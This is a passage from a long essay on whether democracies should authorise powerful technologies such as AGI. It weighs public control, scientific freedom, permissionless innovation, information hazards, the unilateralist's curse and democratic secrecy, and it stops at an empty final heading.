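Some advocates think certain technologies should not be built until the public has agreed to them. Their main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They warn that if the affected public waits, it may lose its chance to shape this agenda.

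The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that for a technology as transformative as AI, any legitimate process would begin with the question of whether to build it. He contrasts this with what AI companies have offered. Anthropic, for example, worked with a non-profit organisation to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what rules its model Claude should follow. The participants had no say in whether Anthropic should develop Claude, and the company decided what to do with their answers.

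The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, criticises OpenAI on similar grounds. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public views on how AI should behave, but the results were only advisory. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, objects in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that such proposals have little to do with real democracy, in which people struggle over power and resources. He and Hahrie Han argue in *AI and Democratic Publics* that scholars concentrate too much on deliberation and selection by lot. If Farrell and Han are right, even an excellent citizens' assembly cannot replace unions, parties and movements that can make a company or a government listen.

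In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every intellectual task. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". These are separate conditions, so the public could still refuse even if every scientist agreed that the technology was safe. This fits the democratic argument, which holds that showing a technology is safe does not amount to public authorisation to build it.

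The signers did not specify what would count as strong buy-in, and a way to measure it will be hard to design. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist who wants a vote on AI, admits he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper." If voters were asked only about superintelligence, someone else would have to decide which systems qualified.

Lovely is confident that the public would reject AGI, but the democratic argument shouldn't depend on that prediction. A company certain of winning a vote would still owe the public one, and an opponent who wants a referendum only because he expects to win it isn't really defending democratic procedure.

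### Himmelreich's objections

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He thinks AI does not by itself raise the problem of legitimacy that democracy is supposed to solve. He also thinks broad participation would duplicate existing institutions, and that the public can overlook moral problems as easily as anyone else. In passages that the Odyssean Institute quotes, he calls such participation "resource intensive" and "morally myopic", and recommends raising the democratic quality of administrative and executive processes instead.

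The worry about resources is serious. Consultations take up evenings, and people with free time and strong opinions tend to dominate them. A night-shift nurse may have more influence through her vote in a general election than through meetings she can't attend.

His claim about duplication holds in some cases but not others. Banking regulators already supervise lending, so a separate assembly on the software that banks use to approve loans might add little. But public participation is redundant only if an existing institution has the power to decide the question at issue. An agency that can fine a developer for misleading customers may have no authority to decide whether the developer should build the system.

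Himmelreich's argument about legitimacy seems right for a photo-editing app, which nobody has to use, but it is less convincing for systems that people cannot avoid. A company can have power over people without giving them orders, as the case of the tomato growers shows.

Himmelreich's alternative is a form of public control, as long as the administrators answer to an elected government and can say no. His objections therefore count against mass participation but do little to weaken the argument for authorisation.

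### Would electricity have needed a vote?

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley worries about what majorities do with this kind of power. He contrasts pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different values live together, with homogenising democracy, in which the majority imposes its idea of a good life on everyone. If a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim voted on everything anyone built there, the Muslims might never get a mosque. Masley thinks it is also obviously wrong to ban a product because half the public hates it, when a quarter likes it and the rest don't care. He thinks opponents of data centres reason the same way when they say that nobody wants AI.

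If unpopularity were enough to stop a technology, many ordinary inventions would have been at risk. Masley does not discuss them, but one of his readers remarks that nothing would ever change if every change had to win a referendum. In an article from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a libertarian organisation, the writer goes further, suggesting that political control would probably have prevented the internet, phones, flight, electricity, printing and perhaps even the wheel. On this view, the market is already a kind of democracy, in which people vote by buying things and have a stake in choosing well.

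Buying things is a poor substitute for voting when the harms fall on other people. A family downwind of a factory can't put pressure on it by boycotting its products if they never bought them. Electricity spread in the United States under a good deal of public control, so its history is weaker evidence against such control than it looks. American cities required early power companies to obtain franchises before they strung wires over the streets, and states later set up commissions to regulate their prices.

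Masley himself accepts important exceptions. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons, and he is very worried that AI will concentrate power or impose huge risks that "citizens never signed up for". He and the advocates of public control disagree more about when democratic control should apply than about whether it ever should.

A reader replying to Masley doubted that there is a clear answer, since we don't let people vote on whether their neighbours' clothes are ugly, yet zoning laws let them object to a skyscraper next door. Another reader pointed to xAI's data centre in Memphis, which burned methane for power in the middle of the city. Masley agreed that some data centres had harmed people, but thought the general reaction was out of proportion.

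*A generative election*, by the journalist Brian Merchant (2026), reports that Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres in November 2026, and all but one went against the data centres. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter. If residents were worried about noise, water or electricity bills, this was normal local government, but if they mainly wanted to stop other people from using chatbots, it was closer to Masley's mosque example. Either way, they were voting on buildings, and a developer that loses in Edgewater can train the same model somewhere else.

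### A threshold for prior agreement

Societies have usually let people build first and passed laws later. This worked tolerably well with cars because each crash did limited harm and legislators could respond with speed limits, licences and seat belts. Advocates of public control can accept this as the norm and still identify cases where it fails.

Regulating a technology after it is built fails when the harm is severe, hard to avoid and practically irreversible. An altered virus that might start a pandemic meets this description, since no later law could undo the deaths. The tomato harvester doesn't, because although it did serious damage, the legislature could have taxed the savings to help displaced workers. A publicly funded university arguably owed those workers a hearing before it built the machine, but it didn't need their permission.

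An irreversible change should require public approval only if it also threatens severe harm. Printing changed Europe permanently, and a rule that covered every permanent change would have required a vote on it. Refusing permission can also do irreversible harm, for instance to patients who die waiting for a drug, and whoever applies the threshold has to count that harm too.

Building first and regulating later also fails when a technology would give its owner enough power to ignore the public. Later regulation is an acceptable substitute for prior agreement only while the public can still regulate. A company or government whose AI let it do without workers, soldiers and voters might threaten that ability. This argument is probably the best answer to Masley, because it exempts nearly all ordinary inventions, such as the light bulb, and covers the concentration of power he fears.

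Someone has to judge in advance whether a project is dangerous enough to require permission, and the builder has an interest in saying that it isn't. An outside body must therefore be able to examine projects that might be dangerous, including many that turn out to be safe, so the duty to disclose covers more projects than the duty to wait for permission. Judging this is harder with AI because each model may be only a little more capable than the last, and a developer could cross the threshold without any single step looking like a decision to do so. Advocates would need to set a measurable threshold in advance, such as a level of performance on dangerous tasks, and accept that it will sometimes be too high or too low.

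### Which public?

A virus that escapes from a laboratory in one country can kill people everywhere. If the people affected must share in the decision, an election in that country is not enough, because it leaves out everyone who lives elsewhere. In his later work, Kitcher widened his ideal discussion to include every human point of view, but no institution comes close to that.

Sharing power with everyone would also mean sharing it with people whose views the builders detest. Masley quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, about an ethics board that Google set up. The board had nine outside members and no legal power to block anything. Campaigners objected to one member, a conservative who had made remarks they considered homophobic and transphobic. The board collapsed within a week, and the company lost interest in the idea. A board that represented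 the world would include many people with more conservative views than that member's.

Masley says he has no interest in what the Taliban think about a private chatbot's values, but he would reconsider if AI came to run the whole of society. His position implies that outsiders have a stronger claim to be heard when AI could affect them more, which seems sensible. Foreigners need no say over a chatbot they can ignore, but they should have much more say over a system that could end their self-government.

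Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested some kind of joint oversight by several democratically elected governments. In an interview that Lovely quotes, he said a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. Joint oversight would reduce that danger, though people under dictatorships would still have no say. Lovely objects to the timing, because Amodei said joint oversight would take years to arrange and has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

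Existing treaties give people a say in hazardous projects in other countries, but rarely the power to block them. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe, governments agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could send radiation across borders. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires its members to consult neighbouring countries before approving certain hazardous projects. Austrians can therefore object to a Czech reactor, and the Czech government must consider their objections, but it can still build the reactor.

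Approval from a single country seems too little for a technology that could kill people everywhere. But if every state had a veto, one brutal government could block a vaccine that the rest of the world wanted. A workable compromise might require authorisation from the country that can stop the work, disclosure of the risks to everyone else, and a treaty for the few projects that could cause a global disaster.

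## The case for leaving research to researchers

Defenders of researchers' freedom accept that builders have duties to the public, but argue that they don't owe anyone a say over which questions they pursue. On this view, a chemist must report her results honestly, keep her solvents out of the river, and obey the same laws on fraud and negligence as everybody else.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

The most influential argument for this freedom is that it makes research more productive. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) imagines a team of helpers who must finish a large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, few pieces will fit together. Giving each helper a full set works only slightly better, because the team will hardly outdo its best member. The helpers do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so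 that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. If one person directed every move, the team could do no more than that person could alone.

Scientists follow each other's work by reading published results. Polanyi contrasts them with women shelling peas, who would shell just as many in separate rooms, whereas isolated scientists would soon run out of good problems.

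In Polanyi's account, scientists also have to satisfy one another. None of them can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlaps form chains from astronomy to medicine. Through this mutual judgment, scientists control appointments, journals and grants. Polanyi admitted that their authority sometimes suppresses original work, but he thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks.

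The model therefore depends on openness among scientists as much as on freedom from public direction. A helper who hides part of the puzzle slows everyone down. A company that keeps its methods secret can't use the argument to defend its independence. Polanyi also explicitly excluded industrial and government laboratories, where a director can usually tell people which pieces to work on.

Polanyi's evidence that central direction fails is rather thin. In 1945 the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that British universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. It recommended a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody even mentioned this to him at Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry. He concluded that a central authority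 cannot effectively improve on what scientists do spontaneously. But one advisory exercise can't establish that, and the centrally planned Human Genome Project later achieved a great deal in basic biology.

Polanyi also argued that nobody can steer research towards useful results, because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC radio programme when someone asked about the technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of any, and a few months later the first atomic bomb exploded. Einstein could not have predicted the bomb when he began his work. But by January 1945 thousands of people were already building it, so Polanyi and Russell lacked secret information more than foresight.

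Even if Polanyi is right about all this, his argument counts only against steering research. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. That is an objection to proposals like Kitcher's for setting the research agenda, but it doesn't show that the public shouldn't be allowed to stop a dangerous experiment. Polanyi thought stopping research would be a loss, though he never denied that a society could do it.

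### Public money and the right to research

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed American wartime research, made a similar case to the president in *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945). He wrote that progress on a broad front comes from "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice". He wanted the government to pay for basic research, leave its content to the researchers, and lift the controls it had imposed during the war.

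Bush wanted to keep research under some democratic control. He proposed a foundation that would distribute the money and answer to the president and Congress. Harry Truman vetoed a 1947 bill to create the foundation because it gave the president too little authority over it. When Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, it let the president appoint the director. Under this arrangement, scientists choose the problems, and elected officials set the budget and can end the funding. The arrangement gives the public no similar control over a company that pays for its own research.

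Polanyi and Bush defend scientific freedom by its results, so their arguments weaken whenever the results are likely to be bad. A right to research would be a stronger defense. Germany's constitution, for example, declares that research is free. In a 2010 article on scientific freedom, the philosopher Torsten Wilholt examined two possible grounds for such a right. One resembles Polanyi's argument about productivity. The other, a political argument, is that citizens need knowledge that powerful people have not shaped in order to form sensible views about how those people govern. A government that could halt any study of air pollution could stop voters from learning that its own policies were making them ill.

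This political argument is a problem for advocates of public control because it shows that democracy itself needs some research that officials can't stop. But Wilholt thinks both arguments have limits, and the political one mainly protects research that informs citizens. It would cover a study of a new pesticide's effects on farmworkers much more clearly than the invention of the pesticide. It would also protect that study from the pesticide's manufacturer.

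In *Science, Democracy, and the Right to Research* (2009), Mark Brown and David Guston ask what kind of right a right to research could be. They prefer the republican view, that rights are claims people make as members of a political community, to the liberal view, that rights shield people from interference. They think every citizen has a general right to free inquiry, but that it doesn't automatically extend to all scientific research. In their view, a scientist who claims a right to do a particular project should expect public debate about what it contributes to democracy.

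An unlimited right to research would be absurd, since it would let a doctor infect prisoners to study a disease. Nearly everyone agrees that researchers may not use such means, however valuable the knowledge. Defenders of research freedom who accept this limit to protect the people in an experiment need a reason not to protect people nearby, who may also catch the disease.

### Who answers for the uses?

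Another defence of researchers' freedom is that discoverers aren't to blame for what others do with their discoveries. In *On Genies and Bottles*, the philosopher David Koepsell (2009) calls this an age-old maxim of scientists whose work has led to deadly technologies. The maxim holds technologists and politicians responsible for how the discoveries are used. If it is true, the public should control the people who build and order weapons rather than the physicists whose discoveries they use.

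Koepsell rejects leaving research to researchers when its effects could be catastrophic. Medical ethics already requires researchers to consider the people they experiment on, and he would extend that concern to humanity as a whole. One of his examples is an Australian experiment with mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. The researchers wanted to control pests by making mice infertile. They added a gene to the virus and found that the altered virus killed even many vaccinated mice.

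The usual reply is that discoverers can't foresee how their work will be used. The mousepox case partly supports this, because the researchers were looking for a contraceptive. But once the mice died, they could see the danger and could no longer plead ignorance when deciding what to do next. Some uses are also easier to foresee than others. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes a statement on biosecurity, endorsed in 2005 by science academies from more than 60 countries, that asks scientists to consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work. That standard excuses Einstein, who could not reasonably have foreseen the atomic bomb in 1905, but not an engineer who was building it at Los Alamos in 1945.

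A more careful version of the maxim appeals to a division of labour, in which scientists produce knowledge and other people manage its uses. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* considers this as a defence of "scientific isolationism", the view that scientists may pursue knowledge without assessing how people are likely to use it. A scientist can hold this view and still work openly. The paper treats the division of labour as the most promising defence but finds that it does not fully succeed. It seems particularly weak where nobody is managing the uses, such as when a virologist leaves safety to regulators in a field that has none.

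One participant in the biotechnology workshops described in *Uncertainties and uncertain risks of emerging biotechnology applications* reported that some biotechnologists consider thinking about uncertain risks "not their job at all". Other participants suggested that people with different expertise might be better at judging long-term effects. That may well be true, but those people can't judge effects they have never heard of. *The Idea of Precaution* points out that researchers are often the first or only people able to recognise the damage their work could do, and says they should alert the authorities and the public early.

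Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, argues that if scientists don't want to weigh the consequences of their work, someone else must, and that person would have to follow the research closely and be able to interfere with it. So scientists can't easily shed this responsibility and keep their autonomy. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who uses the maxim to defend researchers' freedom, because excusing scientists more completely invites more outside control.

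### Dealing with harms as they appear

Advocates of "permissionless innovation" extend the case from science to business. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default. He would have officials intervene in advance only if they can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and would leave courts and regulators to deal with other problems as they arise.

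The online marketplace eBay shows the appeal of letting builders release a technology and fix problems as they appear. When it opened in 1995, nobody could have proved that strangers would trade honestly over the internet. Users soon complained about each other, and the company introduced ratings of buyers and sellers. A licensing agency would have had to guess both the problem and the solution before the launch.

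Advance rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objected that AI regulation would benefit Anthropic and other rich incumbents, which can afford to comply when newcomers cannot. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people who publicised AI dangers of wanting open-source models "regulated out of existence". The worry is reasonable, but it is more about how to write the rules than whether to have any. Legislators can exempt small firms, and a safety test may be worth having even if incumbents support it.

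Lawsuits are an inadequate remedy for a pandemic because a court can make a company pay only as much as it owns. Thierer himself accepts precaution against threats that are probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so much of his disagreement with advocates of public control is about who has to prove what. Extremely powerful AI might cause a catastrophe that no one could have shown in advance to be probable.

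### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for both sides. Permissionless innovation relies on correcting a technology later, when change is difficult, while its opponents rely on judging it early, when people know least. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission of the early 1900s that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with the motor car. Citizens voting on cars then would probably have focused on dust. Decades later people knew far more about cars, but they had already built suburbs where people needed one.

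Governments also get locked into technologies. *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a set of papers on technologies as social experiments, summarises Lotte Asveld's study of European biofuel policy. The European Union at first welcomed biofuels made from crops as a green technology. By the time doubts about their effects grew, many member states had an economic interest in the fuels and fiercely resisted changing the policy. Public control therefore does not guarantee that a society will correct its mistakes.

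Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies that people can correct quickly and cheaply. This suggests a limit on permissionless innovation that doesn't require anyone to predict the harm. eBay could change its rules overnight, so it had little need for permission. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Builders who want to fix problems later must also let others look for them, so even this view requires openness about a technology's effects.

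### Inquiring and deploying

Many of these arguments support the freedom to inquire much better than the freedom to deploy a technology where it affects other people. Polanyi and Wilholt explain why a physicist should be free to work out how a chain reaction might proceed, but not why she should be free to open a power station.

Some experiments put outsiders at risk before anyone deploys the technology. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field in Chicago. Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the project, did not ask the university's president for permission because he expected a refusal. Fermi's calculations were sound and nothing went wrong, but the people of Chicago were exposed to the risk without knowing it. Freedom of inquiry doesn't settle whether Compton had the right to take that risk for them, just as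 it wouldn't if he had been selling electricity.

The freedom to inquire also gives limited protection to an AI company, which often develops a model in order to sell it. It protects an engineer who studies why models deceive their users, and perhaps one who trains a small model to find out, but releasing a model to millions of people needs a different defence.

### What Dario Amodei defends

In November 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the head of OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." According to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, Amodei gave this discomfort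 as one reason he had always advocated regulation, and he has since proposed mandatory testing.

*Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) presents Amodei as explaining why voters shouldn't decide AI's future. Amodei's published answers to CBS in 2025 and early 2026 suggest that he thinks they should. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he also wrote in November 2026 that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

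Amodei does defend a company's freedom to decide what it sells. In February 2026 the US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the interviewer asked why Americans should trust him rather than their government. "We can choose to sell or not sell whatever we want," he answered, adding that the government could use another supplier. He also thought Anthropic was a good judge of what its models could do reliably. But he agreed that the arrangement was "not tenable" in the long term and said Congress needed to act.

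A right to refuse a sale is easier to justify than a right to build, because refusing to supply a surveillance system does not impose a new danger on anyone. Refusal can still affect the public. Amodei said military officers had told him that losing Anthropic's technology would set them back six to twelve months, or maybe longer. If so, the military had come to depend on a new technology very quickly, much as Collingridge would have expected.

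None of this answers Lovely's objection that nobody voted for Anthropic to build such powerful AI in the first place. Amodei supports laws that would bind his company, but he has not held back its work until they pass, even though he told CBS that Congress "doesn't move fast". This is consistent, just as a factory owner can campaign for a pollution law while running the factory. But an owner who believes the law is necessary already has a good reason to install filters before it passes.

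## The case for secrecy with confidential oversight

Polanyi's scientists and Kantrowitz's outside critics both need published results. But a published result also reaches people who would misuse it, and nobody can take it back. Supporters of confidential oversight therefore want builders of the most dangerous technologies to answer to an authorised body that sees everything, rather than inform the public.

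This view holds that some true information should stay secret, but that whoever has it should not be the only judge of how to use it. If a company says its methods are too dangerous to publish, that is a reason to keep them from the public, but not from a regulator with security clearance.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways in which true information can cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted them partly by the kind of information shared. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, a physicist who heard in 1939 that splitting uranium might make a bomb could start work without a blueprint. Even learning that something is possible helps people who want to copy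 it, because they know that trying won't be a waste of time.

An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. A government that announces which kind of attack it fears most helps that person narrow the choice.

These distinctions show how hard it is to keep the right things secret. An editor who cuts the protocol from a paper removes the data hazard, but the title may still reveal the idea. Clumsy secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

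Bostrom also classified hazards by the kind of harm they lead to. An enemy hazard strengthens a particular adversary, as when spies steal the plans of a new weapon. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives many people abilities that some of them will misuse or have accidents with. Secrecy may be enough to keep plans from one enemy, but it can only delay a development hazard if other people are likely to make the same discovery. Someone may then have to decide whether to pursue the technology at all. Bostrom thought even a country far ahead in weapons might be wise to slow its own research. If it rushed to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could, it might only bring forward the day they had one too.

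The catalogue alone doesn't justify secrecy. Bostrom didn't estimate how common or serious these harms are, and he thought the best response was often to do nothing, because information is so useful. He warned that rules restricting information have often served special interests, and quoted Kantrowitz in support. He also described a norm hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of truthful reporting. For example, a virologist used to omitting dangerous mutations may become more willing to omit an embarrassing accident.

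A common principle in research policy is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". In *Contours of a research ethics and integrity perspective on open science*, Lindemann and Häberlein (2023) accept that possible misuse can justify closing research, but point out that the principle leaves the limits undefined. They also warn researchers not to use such worries as an excuse for unlimited secrecy. Someone has to decide what is necessary, and a researcher who fears that a rival will publish first has a selfish reason to judge openness dangerous.

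### Which parts of AI development to open

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom treated openness about AI as several separate choices and reached different conclusions about them.

He worried most about openness in scientific findings and source code. If all developers have the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front when somebody is about to build superintelligence. Suppose that making such a system controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. A safety measure that makes the system slower creates the same problem.

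Openness about safety methods seemed to him "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much about other things. He suggested that outsiders might be especially useful here, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He also generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance. Rivals who expect to share in a project's benefits have less reason to cut corners to beat it. Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, but he thought it might also intensify the race.

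Bostrom acknowledged that secrecy about code makes it more likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI. A developer could publish its early work and become secretive later, so early openness does not guarantee that it will share anything in the end.

When Bostrom wrote this, the leading companies published much of their research. They have since become far more secretive about their methods, so on this point his argument supports what they already do. But it doesn't support hiding safety research or plans, and he thought it desirable for outsiders to supervise a project's plans and goals. His main reason for keeping code secret was that a developer with a clear lead could slow down without being overtaken, so a company that keeps its code secret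 and races anyway can't use that reason to justify its secrecy.

### Ten laboratories and one mistake

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why a laboratory's own careful judgment of these hazards isn't enough when several laboratories face the same choice. Suppose ten groups have found the same dangerous result, and a single release would make it public. All ten want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the result safe to release. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one group releases the result.

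This is the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if no group is selfish or biased on average, because the most optimistic group makes the decision. The more groups there are, the more that group is likely to overestimate the benefits. If each of N groups independently makes the mistake with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

To work out p, Bostrom and colleagues assume that each agent's estimate equals the action's true value plus a random error. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the action's true value is −1, so it does more harm than good. A single agent will mistake it for a good idea about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

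The paper's clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person who was optimistic about the outcome, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

Now suppose at least six of the ten groups must agree before anyone releases the result. There are 210 ways to choose six groups out of ten, so the chance that exactly six are wrong is 210 × 0.05^6 × 0.95^4. Adding the much smaller chances that seven or more are wrong gives about three in a million.

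Both results assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. Scientists who trained together and trust the same faulty animal study will tend to be wrong together. If all ten groups always reached the same judgement, the chance of a wrongful release would be 5% whether or not they voted. Even a 1% chance that a bad study misleads every group would make the vote fail at least 1% of the time, more than 3,000 times as often as if their mistakes were independent. An oversight body therefore needs members who would make different mistakes.

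Giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem. If any one of ten groups can block a safe and useful result, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is about a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. A majority vote protects against both kinds of mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to building as to publishing. If ten laboratories can each build a dangerous virus or switch on a dangerous AI system, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is again a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. A laboratory that keeps its methods secret avoids the risk of publishing unilaterally, but it runs the same kind of risk if it decides alone to build. Secrecy can increase that risk, because other groups can't object to a project they don't know about.

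Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could demand stronger evidence before acting, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. They could also share what they know with each other, but that is difficult when the information is itself dangerous. A confidential body has an advantage here, because the groups can compare their reasons through it without telling everyone else.

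Deciding who should vote is also difficult. A laboratory that thought the work was a bad idea may never have learned how to do it, so a vote among capable laboratories would leave out many sceptics. Bostrom and colleagues also mention a moral case for including everyone the decision affects. Their arithmetic supports making the decision jointly, but it doesn't show that only experts should take part.

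Conformity can be dangerous too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his peers with access presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had followed their principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. His documents also helped citizens judge their government, and hardly anyone could have used them to build a weapon.

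### Secrets the public has approved

A body that keeps secrets from the public needs the authority to do so, and the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) argued in *Democratic Secrecy* that this authority can come from the public itself. In a passage quoted by Mokrosinska (2018) in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, he wrote that "the very same democratic values" that count against secrecy also supply some of the strongest reasons for it. Citizens may want a policy that would fail if officials revealed every detail. Voters can support surprise tax inspections, for example, which work only if taxpayers don't know when the inspector is coming.

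Thompson's solution was "second order publicity about first order secrecy." Officials may hide the details if they admit that they are hiding something and let the public debate the rules for doing so. Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* quotes the conditions that Thompson and Amy Gutmann set for such secrecy. The policy itself must be public, and citizens must have a chance to decide in advance whether it is justified and to review the details afterwards.

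For research on altered flu viruses, a legislature could openly pass a law that lets an agency withhold the methods of certain experiments. The public would still know which laboratories did such work, what the main risks were, and who could stop it. This would largely meet the demand for public authorisation. A company that shows its safety tests to experts it chose doesn't meet that demand, because the public never approved the arrangement.

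Mokrosinska suggests that Thompson's essay also contains a weaker idea, that secrecy may be acceptable if citizens would consent to it given the chance. This condition seems too easy to satisfy, since nearly every official with a secret believes that sensible citizens would approve. Immanuel Kant's publicity test raises a similar worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test is whether the principle behind an action could survive disclosure, so it may leave room for keeping the action itself secret. David Luban, quoted in the encyclopedia, answers roughly that officials will more reliably adopt policies that could withstand publicity if they expect those policies to be made public.

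Sagar objects that debating a policy can itself reveal too much. Some secrets work only if nobody knows they exist, and the officials who hold them get to judge whether a debate would be too costly. For decades American officials resisted disclosing even the total intelligence budget because they thought it would lead to questions about the details. Congress has required the government to publish the total since 2007, and this hasn't forced officials to explain how they spend it, so their fear was probably exaggerated. The objection also seems weaker for dangerous technology than for spying, since a government can usually admit that it oversees work on altered viruses without helping anyone make one.

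### How disclosure can distort expert work

Some critics of transparency think it can make expert work worse as well as more dangerous. *Transparency in Public Science* (Jasanoff, 2006) argues that disclosure is useful only if it reaches people who can interpret it. After a disastrous gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the United States required factories to report their toxic emissions, but ordinary residents couldn't make much use of the raw figures until specialist organisations interpreted them.

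Jasanoff also describes how companies can use a right to scrutinise evidence to delay regulation. The Data Quality Act of 2000, which an industry lobbyist wrote, let outsiders challenge the science that American agencies relied on. The lobbyist's organisation used it to contest the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that the weedkiller atrazine disrupts animals' hormones. The organisation relied on studies funded by Eco-Risk, a private company that atrazine's manufacturer had turned to for research. A scientist whom Eco-Risk had hired found that atrazine harmed tadpoles, but his contract prevented him from publishing this. The agency eventually chose further monitoring over tighter restrictions.

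One of Jasanoff's remedies is a "stopping rule", which ends a debate when more scrutiny would no longer serve the public. Judges and policymakers would first ask whether the earlier debate was adequate. But the atrazine case also supports more openness, because the tadpole result might have come out if the same disclosure rules had covered private research. Jasanoff also sees this unequal treatment as a problem, and she strongly criticises drug companies that hide unfavourable trials.

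In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that transparency can distort experts' decisions, because experts often have reasons that only people with similar training can understand. If they must justify themselves to outsiders, they may invent simpler reasons or avoid decisions they can't easily explain. An experienced inspector might distrust a laboratory because of many small signs that would mean nothing to a newspaper reader. If she has to defend every order in public, she may focus instead on problems anyone can recognize, such as missing signatures. Nguyen grants that transparency also exposes corruption and bias, so he thinks societies face a trade-off.

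Stephen John denies that scientists have a basic duty to be transparent. He worries that many people have an idealised picture of science and may stop trusting sound results when they learn how scientists actually work. In 2009 hackers released more than a thousand emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and many readers took a remark about a "trick" for presenting data as a confession of fraud. Several inquiries found no fraud, but one, led by Muir Russell, criticised the researchers for not being open enough. Their earlier reluctance to share information probably made the emails look worse.

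Nguyen and John give good reasons to protect experts' private discussions, but those reasons don't extend to accident records or final decisions. An inspector, for example, can publish her orders while keeping her notes confidential.

### Who checks the checker?

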